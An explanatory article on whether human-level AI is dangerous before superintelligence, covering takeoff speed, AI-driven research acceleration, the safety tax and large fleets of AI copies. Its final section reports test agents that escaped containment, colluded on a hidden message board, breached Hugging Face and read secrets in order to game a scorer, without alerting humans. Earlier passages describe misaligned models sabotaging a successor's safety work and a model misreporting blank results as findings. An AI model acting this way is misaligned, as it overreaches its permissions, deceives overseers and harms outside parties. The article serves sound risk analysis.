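# Is it dangerous to deploy human-level AI before superintelligence? Timing and deployment trade-offs

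## Human-level AI, superintelligence and the choices between them

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled human professionals. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at practically all intellectual work. Human-level systems may exist for months or years before superintelligent ones, and researchers call the transition between them the takeoff. They disagree about whether that interval would make the outcome safer or more dangerous, whether companies should deploy human-level systems widely during it, and how long to wait before going beyond human level.

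"Human-level AI" and "superintelligence" describe a system's ability, not whether it is conscious or pursues the goals its developers and users intended. Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues other goals. Much of the fear about superintelligence is that it could be misaligned and too capable for people to correct.

### An uneven boundary

Today's systems are well past human level in some kinds of work and well short of it in others, although the definitions suggest a single line that a system crosses on a particular day. A model may prove a hard theorem and then botch a task that a junior researcher does every week.

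In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, 2026), entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick deliberately defines AGI narrowly, as an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people do on a computer. This excludes physical work, dealings with other people and most whole jobs. Even by this definition, he judged Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, to be only "almost" there, and called it "jagged AGI". In one trial, he asked it for original research. The model picked a question, found public data and wrote a paper on the fees governments charge to register a company. When Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17 percent, without a comparable rise in later business activity. Mollick spent less than an hour on work that would have taken a person months. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model responded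 to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything. It also didn't register the hypothesis and methods in advance, though he had asked it to.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models more systematically on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six leading models by the standards they apply to colleagues. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the blanks as a key finding about those models. Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failed task because somebody still has to find and fix each fault, and the items a model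 gets right may be the easy ones. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newer ones in its title, met the standard for an employee.

Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. Human-level AI will probably arrive this way, one task at a time, with no clear date for the start of the period between it and superintelligence.

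Forecasters therefore use narrower markers, most of them tied to AI research, because that work produces the next system. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a Superhuman AI Researcher as arriving roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which puts it above human level as defined here and close to superintelligence. A company could reach the researcher marker, and the takeoff could begin, while its models still did ordinary office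 work badly.

### Where the idea of an interval came from

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the worry about machines surpassing humans to a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing. He thought that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Gizmodo and most later accounts quote this passage. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it, yet he opened the paper with an argument for haste: "The survival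 of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He did not settle how long the explosion would take.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the duration of the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, or "takeoff", as a separate question. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, reports that he called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. The guide's author was not persuaded, and called the case for speed one of the most controversial arguments in the book. Later writers often use "slow" for a transition of several years, which is moderate by Bostrom's definition.

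The question of whether to deploy human-level AI before superintelligence arises only if the takeoff from one to the other is long enough. If it lasts an afternoon, nobody will have time to sell human-level AI, study it or regulate it, and only preparations made beforehand will count. If it lasts two years, people will use human-level systems in offices and laboratories while developers build their successors. There will be time to find and correct faults, but also to misuse the systems, grow dependent on them, or conclude from a year without serious problems that the warnings were exaggerated.

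### Where AI stands in December 2026

No existing system meets the definition of human-level AI, but the best ones come close in a growing number of fields. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 for an operating system, and the model, starting from an empty folder, directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced one that boots on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026). But leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts on a test of everyday chores involving email, calendars and receipts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* (2026). Models have also begun to speed up the work of the companies that build them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in November that progress at Anthropic had very roughly doubled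 in pace, mostly thanks to AI, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. Largely on that evidence, Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), thinks such forecasts are much too fast, based on records from inside OpenAI and Google in which models handle only much shorter real tasks than benchmarks imply.

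### Training, using, releasing and building the successor

People in this debate often use "deployment" loosely, without distinguishing between four decisions: to train a system, to use it inside the company, to release it, and to build the next one.

A developer can train a system without deploying it, and only study it in a secure laboratory. This still carries some danger, because other people may steal it. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trained a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably obtain the recipe and perhaps the model itself.

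Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, including for AI research, before releasing it or without ever doing so. Outsiders see little of this use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, and that the recent acceleration is visible only when the unreleased models are included.

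General deployment makes a model available to customers or the public at scale, though some versions may be more restricted than others. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic trained a single model and released it on two sets of terms. Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse, is open to every paying subscriber. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for the other version, Claude Mythos 5.2.

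The remaining decision is whether to build a more capable successor, and it depends much more on internal use of the current model than on its release. One company could sell a human-level model worldwide and train nothing stronger, while another could release nothing, use thousands of copies for AI research, and reach superintelligence sooner. The second company would look more cautious from outside, and a rule that covered only public releases would not apply to it.

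Bostrom's more recent *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) separates the time until AGI is technically deployable from any further delay people choose before deploying it at scale. He thinks the first period is hard to change because technical difficulty and competitive investment largely determine it. Company leaders or policymakers have more control over the second, at least in some scenarios. His model treats the launch as a single event, though he grants that the real process may be a series of small advances and deployments with no identifiable launch. He also does not define AGI and superintelligence precisely because, he says, his argument does not depend on the difference. The difference does matter for human-level AI, because a pause at that level happens before anyone has built a superintelligence, whereas a pause to examine a finished superintelligence before release happens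 when the dangerous system already exists.

### Transition risk and background risk

Deciding when to launch superintelligence involves weighing two kinds of risk. Transition risk is the one-off chance that the launch ends in catastrophe. Background risk, which some writers call state risk, is the danger from disease, ageing, war and existing technology that accumulates with every year of waiting. Delay lowers transition risk if people use the time to make the system safer, but it also prolongs exposure to background risk.

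Bostrom compares building AGI to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette made by critics of the AGI race, because a person can stay safe by declining to play. Humanity has no such option, since about 170,000 people die every day. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but gradually rising daily risk of death. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death but offers the prospect of many healthier years if it succeeds. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much he values the later years, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Progress in safety research corresponds to finding a better surgeon. Waiting makes sense as long as the surgeon's skill improves fast enough to make up for the progress of the disease.

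The background risks people face without superintelligence could also change during a delay, partly because of human-level AI itself. Systems just short of AGI might spread the ability to make new bioweapons, fill the sky with autonomous drones, or raise the stakes between great powers enough to start a war. They might also lead to medical breakthroughs, but clinical trials and worldwide distribution take years, so Bostrom thinks a sudden change in death rates around that time would more likely be an increase. A long halt at human level would therefore avoid the dangers of superintelligence for the time being but prolong exposure to those of human-level systems.

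The surgery comparison supports haste more strongly the better the odds of surviving the operation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a global ban on advanced AI, regard catastrophe as almost certain with anything like present methods. A patient who faced such odds would decline the operation. On Bostrom's reading, even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

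The comparison also leaves out consent and future generations. A patient decides for himself, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone alive, mostly without asking them. And a patient's death in surgery does not prevent all later generations from existing, as human extinction would. Bostrom's paper deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he acknowledges that existential risk becomes the central concern once future people count as well. Someone who gives weight to those people has reason to accept a longer wait than the patient would.

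### Three questions and three answers

Whether it is dangerous to deploy human-level AI before superintelligence involves three questions. The first is whether human-level systems would lead to superintelligence before anyone could make it safe. The second is whether human-level AI would be dangerous even if nobody ever built anything stronger. The third is when to use whatever delay is possible. Slowing down has drawbacks and is hard to arrange, so a developer or a government may get only one chance at it, and has to choose whether to slow down before human-level AI exists or after.

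A person's view of human-level AI need not match their view of superintelligence. Someone who thinks human-level AI is harmless but the takeoff to superintelligence is deadly may welcome wide commercial use of human-level models while opposing any use of them in AI research. Someone else may fear engineered pandemics more than AI takeover, and see superintelligence as protection against them. Two people who agree about both dangers may still disagree about when to pause. One may want to pause at human level because they expect to learn the most from studying real human-level systems, while the other may want to pause earlier because they doubt that anyone will manage to stop once those systems exist.

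There are three main positions. The first is to build both human-level AI and superintelligence as soon as possible, with no deliberate pause. The second is to move quickly to AGI and then wait for a while before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The third is to halt frontier development now, until both security and the methods for keeping AI to its intended goals are much better. *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the OpenAI board member Paul Christiano holds this third view.

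## How human-level AI could speed up its own successors

All three positions depend on how much time passes between human-level AI and superintelligence. Human-level AI may itself shorten that time, because Good's argument about machines that design better machines already applies once AI can do research as well as people.

### The automation loop

Much of AI research is a cycle of small experiments. A researcher thinks of a change to the training data or method, designs a test, writes the code, runs it on the company's chips and interprets the result. Most ideas fail, but the successful ones go into the next large training run, which produces a better model.

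AI can take over this cycle one step at a time. Coding came early, since a computer can often check whether a program works. The training run produces a better model, which does more of the next round of research and does it better. This feedback loop can continue without new chips, because a better training method gets a more capable model out of the same hardware. A company can adopt a new method in weeks, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build.

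*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a workshop of 20 experts, describes two possible feedback loops in AI development. AI agents might improve the algorithms behind AI and so become better at improving algorithms. Or the learning method might stay fixed while models write training data, learn from it, and then write better data. The paper calls both hypotheses speculative.

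People still take part in developing each new model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described the current division of labour in a November 2026 letter to the prime minister. Inc. Russia reports that Claude models did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AI contributed substantially to more than 90% of the research, but Anthropic had not yet seen a new model developed without people. The average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year. Many of these figures are the companies' own estimates.

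### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Better AI can do more of the research needed to build its successors, but the easy improvements come first, so each further improvement takes more research than the last. A simple model shows which effect is stronger.

Let S be the level of the software, meaning the capability a company gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let I be the company's total research input to date. The model assumes S = I^r, where r measures how strongly research input improves the software. Doubling the total research input multiplies S by 2.3 if r is 1.2, but by only 1.7 if r is 0.8. The model also assumes that AI does all the research, so new input arrives at a rate proportional to S.

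Input therefore grows at a rate proportional to I^r, and the time S takes to double is proportional to I^(1−r). Input grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) with each doubling of S, so each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if r is below 1. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
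| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.89 | 1 | 1.19 |
| Second doubling | 5.3 months | 6 months | 7.1 months |
| Third doubling | 4.8 months | 6 months | 8.5 months |
| Seventh doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 17 months |
| Time for five doublings (32-fold) | 24 months | 30 months | 44 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 38 months | 60 months | 148 months |

With r at 1.2, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 55 months. No real software can improve without limit, so the model must fail before then. The result implies only that the loop keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. With r at 0.8, there is no explosion, but software still improves 32-fold in under four years.

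The early doublings are similar in the two cases. The second doubling takes 5.3 months in one and 7.1 in the other, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide. A company in the first year of the loop might not be able to tell which case it was in.

Researchers have not settled whether r is above or below 1. They can compare how fast research effort and software improved in the past, but computing power grew over the same years, and its contribution is hard to separate from the researchers'. r may also change over time, since returns may fall as software approaches its limits. Clymer and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Eth and Davidson for the possibility of rapid acceleration, but say it may never happen. A toy model by Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues used in November, predicts superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that software progress can accelerate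 without more hardware, which means r is above 1.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that the loop has begun comes from METR, which sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews.

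Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that progress was "around twice" as fast, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

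A faster rise in scores doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Epoch AI's earlier *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) identified one such cause. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single invention like this can raise the rate of progress without AI speeding up its own development.

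The size of the acceleration also depends on the analysis. The news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analysis choices gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae reports that METR said the estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

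Outsiders can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. The redactions especially frustrated critics who, as Mother Jones reports, have questioned whether METR can serve as a check on a company whose cooperation it relies on. McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but found it hard to say exactly how much.

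Some Anthropic employees gave far higher figures, estimating in informal Slack polls in October that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a speedup in one person's work can differ from the speedup for the whole company. For example, an engineer who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for an experiment to finish.

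METR had also seen that such impressions can mislead. In its early 2025 trial with open-source programmers, tasks took 19% longer with AI than without. METR (2026) reported in February that when some of the same programmers took part again, their tasks took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, tasks took only 4% less time. The true gain may be larger, because the experiment tended to miss the people and tasks that benefited most from AI.

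Together, these findings are good evidence that AI now meaningfully speeds up research at one leading company. They don't show that the speed-up will become self-reinforcing, which would require models to improve at the parts of research that still need people.

### Choosing the right experiment

Forecasters watch research taste most closely, meaning the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. An AI with good taste learns more from each hour of computing. A thousand fast AI programmers without it would mostly produce experiments that weren't worth running.

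In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested the experimental part of this ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, did the programming so that programming skill wouldn't be mistaken for research skill. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a widely used AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used their best attempt on each task as the standard.

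Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less experimental computing and at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

These results are less decisive than they look. With only eight tasks, the confidence interval for the 2.3 figure runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 may be only slightly more efficient than the best human attempts. When Sherburn measured the final quality of the models' work instead of the computing they needed to match an expert, the recent acceleration disappeared, and performance kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Models seem to be getting to a good answer much faster without their answers improving any faster than before. TasteVal also gives the model its research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model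 can recognise a problem worth solving.

### The forecasts for 2027

Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to work out dates. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. Making every employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by much less, because progress also depends on computing power.

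They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in research taste linearly, with no further speed-up from automation, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's records of how many research tasks it has automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The group's full model, which includes the automation loop, gave February 2027 when the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up now. The date moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, which implies slower growth since May than most of those simulations had.

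The methods agree fairly well, but several rest on the same evidence, and the forecasters name the METR report as their biggest influence. Three months earlier, the group had announced that its timelines had hardly changed. *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Eli Lifland saying his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Because this shift rests largely on one heavily redacted report, it could reverse if the next one disappoints. Mowshowitz argues instead that the companies had described the acceleration for months and that forecasters should have believed them sooner, though he also warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

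### Limits on chips, experiments and judgement

All the AI researchers at a company share its chips. Ten times as many researchers with the same chips can think ten times as much, but they can't run ten times as many experiments. The simple model, in which an AI that is twice as good does twice as much research, leaves out this limit. Some effects also show up only in large training runs, which take weeks or months however clever the researcher is.

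Suppose that experiments have to wait for chips, so doubling the software level, S, raises useful research by 62% instead of 100%. Research input is then proportional to S^0.7, and the loop accelerates only if r is above about 1.43. With r at 1.2, each doubling would take about 10% longer than the last, and progress that looked explosive in the table would gradually slow down.

Better research taste eases the limit that chips place on experiments. If a model needs half as many experiments to learn the same thing, the company gains as much as it would from doubling its chips for experiments. TasteVal's most favourable result suggests that models are easing this limit quickly. More efficient software also lets each experiment run on fewer chips.

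METR looked for such limits inside Anthropic and saw no sign that algorithms, chips or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as more information came in, and it was not confident in the conclusion. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these limits, so readers have to rely on METR's word. The AI Security Institute still thinks progress could slow because of shortages of computing power and new training data, and because models can't reliably interpret ambiguous results without help. GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted its results at Epoch, for example, when it presented its blank answers as a discovery.

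Ramez Naam gives that weakness more weight, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark right or wrong, unlike most real research. OpenAI's own records show that the length of real tasks its models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 (the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario) or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam says the gap is widening. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not released comparable records, so his evidence and METR's mostly cover different companies. They also cover different kinds of work, so AI could have begun improving twice as fast at well-specified tasks while improving slowly at untidy ones.

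In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) conclude from tests of public models that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a fast takeoff. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay on their site AI Snake Oil, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, making products with it, and the slow process by which people and organisations learn to use those products. They expect this last stage to set the pace.

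Their evidence comes from settings where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Even in ordinary work, adoption was shallower than headlines suggested. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

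This is a strong argument against sudden change in the whole economy. It is weaker against the automation loop, because the company that invents a better research method is also the first to use it. An internal research tool doesn't need a regulator's approval or a hospital to retrain its staff. A failed experiment usually wastes some computing time, whereas a missed case of sepsis may kill a patient. The rise from under 1% to 26% of research tasks at Anthropic within six months is much faster than the adoption Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

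The sepsis tool also looked excellent until it was used in real work, which is a reason for caution when forecasting from benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that a very capable model in a data centre still has to go through slow human institutions before it changes much. That is true of most of its benefits, such as new drugs, which need clinical trials, but a cyberattack can do harm without its victim adopting anything. If capability rises quickly inside companies and use spreads slowly outside them, governments and hospitals will also have had little practice with AI by the time a superintelligence arrives.

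Narayanan and Kapoor present their essay as a worldview and don't try to answer every counter-argument. They think superintelligence, as usually conceived, is incoherent, and that it is futile to plan for a world beyond the one they describe. Someone who shares that view has little reason to fear that a period of human-level AI will lead to something worse.

### Why safety may fall behind

If the loop speeds up, safety research could in principle speed up just as much, but several things make that unlikely to happen by itself.

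Capability is easier to measure than safety. A developer can give a model a thousand programming problems, count the solutions and train it to solve more of them. Developers can't score in the same way how a model will behave in situations that no one has thought to test. Researchers at Anthropic met this difficulty when they built TASTE, a benchmark for judging which of two safety research proposals is better. They had experienced safety researchers rate the proposals, kept 92 comparisons and designed the test to maximize agreement. They still estimate that a human researcher would agree with the answers only 77% of the time. AI improves fastest where developers can tell it clearly whether it succeeded, so it may learn to make models more capable before it learns to make them safer. How much AI can help with safety research is also central to the dispute over when to pause.

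Speed creates a second difficulty, which Clymer and colleagues call adaptation lag. Developers need time to test each new safeguard, and governments need time to understand a threat and respond to it. If the software level doubles in three months instead of six, both have half as long. Governments may not know how far AI has advanced, because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release. The AI Security Institute expects the companies' own checks to lag too. Once AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can review, companies will have to use other AI systems for some of the reviewing, and any errors those systems miss can carry over into the next generation.

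The third difficulty is that the model doing the research may be misaligned. It could add examples that favour its own goals to the data it writes for its successor, falsify the results of a safety experiment, or insert bugs that delay one. Some developers also use AI models to judge whether other models behave well, and a misaligned judge could approve bad behaviour. The successor might then inherit the goals of the model that helped build it, and be better at hiding them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* raises the possibility that a company could one day catch a model trying to align its successor to itself. This risk is one reason for proposals to make companies wait before they use a new model for research.

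Researchers have little evidence that any of this has happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Clymer and colleagues think companies still have ways to prevent sabotage. People can inspect the training data, monitor what agents do with the chips, and refuse to accept an AI system's judgement on safety without strong evidence that it is trustworthy. But each of these takes human attention, and the loop saves time largely by removing people from the work.

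### The safety tax

The safety tax is the extra resources needed to make an AI system safe, beyond those needed to make it capable. The philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt treats this tax as varying with the system's capability. On the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, he places the peak risk at mild-to-moderate superintelligence.

The case for that placement rests on comparing how much safety requires at each level of capability with the help developers have in achieving it. With weaker systems, people can check most of the work, shut a system down if it misbehaves and recover from most mistakes. Making a very strong superintelligence safe may be extremely demanding, but developers who have come that far safely will have trustworthy and very capable AI to do the work. Developers are least able to meet the high safety requirements of the systems in between, which can already outwit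 their overseers and cause a catastrophe while safety methods still come from people and weaker models.

On this account, the automation loop is dangerous mainly because it could carry a company through that stretch too fast. In the table, with r at 1.2, the first doubling takes six months and the seventh takes three. If the peak falls around the seventh doubling, developers have the least time when safety takes the most work. *How to pace the US frontier* similarly favors slowing down late in the takeoff, when going too fast is riskier and smarter AI can make better use of the extra time. In its illustrative scenario, 1.5 years pass at full speed between the automation of coding and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly. Requiring companies to pass risk assessments might lower that chance to about 40%. The AI Futures Project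 stresses that it is very uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty.

The peak moves if the assumptions behind it are wrong. If safety methods that work on human-level systems carry over easily to stronger ones, the safety tax may never rise very high. If those methods stop working without anyone noticing, developers won't be able to trust the help they count on at higher levels, and the danger will keep growing past the point where Cotton-Barratt expects it to fall. A peak above human level also doesn't make human-level AI safe to use in research. A flaw that a human-level model passes on to its successors might do no harm for several generations and then appear in a system people can no longer correct.

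## What harm human-level AI could do by itself

If the automation loop stopped at human level, human-level systems would still be in use, and some writers think these could cause a catastrophe without building a successor. One skilled professional can usually do only limited damage, but a developer could run millions of copies of an equally skilled system, and governments and armies could give those copies work they now depend on people to do.

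### Millions of copies

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the developer of the first human-level system could run a great many copies on the machines that trained it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argues from this that a population of skilled AIs comparable in size to humanity would threaten civilisation, even if none of them was cleverer than a person. He assumes that each AI can do only what a person can do while working remotely from a computer, so his argument doesn't depend on the older fear that a superintelligence would invent irresistible weapons. He also supposes, without trying to prove it, that the copies want to overpower humanity and would work together. They could then earn money, buy more computing power, win human allies and wait for a good moment to act.

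Karnofsky estimated that the computers used to train a human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The estimate is now dated, because it assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, after 14 more years of growth in computing.

Newer estimates start from the computers companies already have. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, compared the amount of text OpenAI's models process in a day with the amount a person processes while reading, thinking and writing. Epoch AI, which published the analysis, estimated 7 million digital workers, although the article's summary gives the figure as tens of millions. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to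 Epoch AI. If that growth has continued and OpenAI still uses the same share of its computing power to run models, the 7 million estimate would be about 35 million as of December 2026.

A similar calculation works for the whole world. The blogger caseymilkweed estimated in *Compute as People* that an H100 chip does an hour of expert work in half an hour. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. If all of them ran models rather than trained them, they would do the work of 30 million people at any moment. Chips also run nights and weekends, so this comes to about 125 million full-time employees, or an eighth of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers.

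Forecasts for the next year or so are higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a model will be able to run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed.

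| Estimate | Computers counted | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, 2022 (historical) | Those that train the first human-level system, around 2036 | Several hundred million |
| Denain and colleagues, October 2025 | OpenAI's | 7 million |
| The same, with fourfold yearly growth to December 2026 | OpenAI's | About 35 million |
| caseymilkweed's ratio applied to 15 million chips | All AI chips in the world | About 125 million |
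| AI 2027, for the end of 2027 | 6% of one leading company's | 50 million |

One company's AI workforce today is therefore perhaps a tenth the size of Karnofsky's. It could reach Karnofsky's figure around 2027 at the upper end of Amodei's range. But the present-day figures cover only tasks that models can already do. A system that could do nearly all professional work might need more computing power per hour of work, which would reduce the number of AI workers a company could run.

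Large numbers of AI copies are dangerous only if they act together against people, and most would be busy with separate tasks for different customers. People could also switch off the data centres, and rival companies' AIs might oppose one another. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky replies that AIs with enough money or human help could keep some computers out of people's reach, and that rivalry between companies wouldn't protect people if the companies' AIs sided with each other. He expects some warning signs, but notes that revolutions can turn from scattered unrest into open fighting very quickly.

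His reply about switching off the computers is the weakest, because at first only a few large, well-known data centres could run so many copies, and he grants that this would make a takeover harder. His reply about rivals depends on AIs cooperating without being designed to. That was speculation in 2022, but agents at OpenAI have since cooperated in this way on a small scale.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

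In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, running as agents, could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in separate sealed environments, without the safeguards it puts on its public models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet, set up an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems and gained full control of one of its research clusters.

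The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later found that the agents already had a way to obtain the answers, and that most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They wrongly expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI (2026) had first described the break-in as a hunt for solutions.

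*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board within a week and 700 of them joined the attack. They divided up the work, and some ended their own runs early to gather information for the others. A few agents refused to take part and wrote that the attack was unethical. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that three to six agents briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

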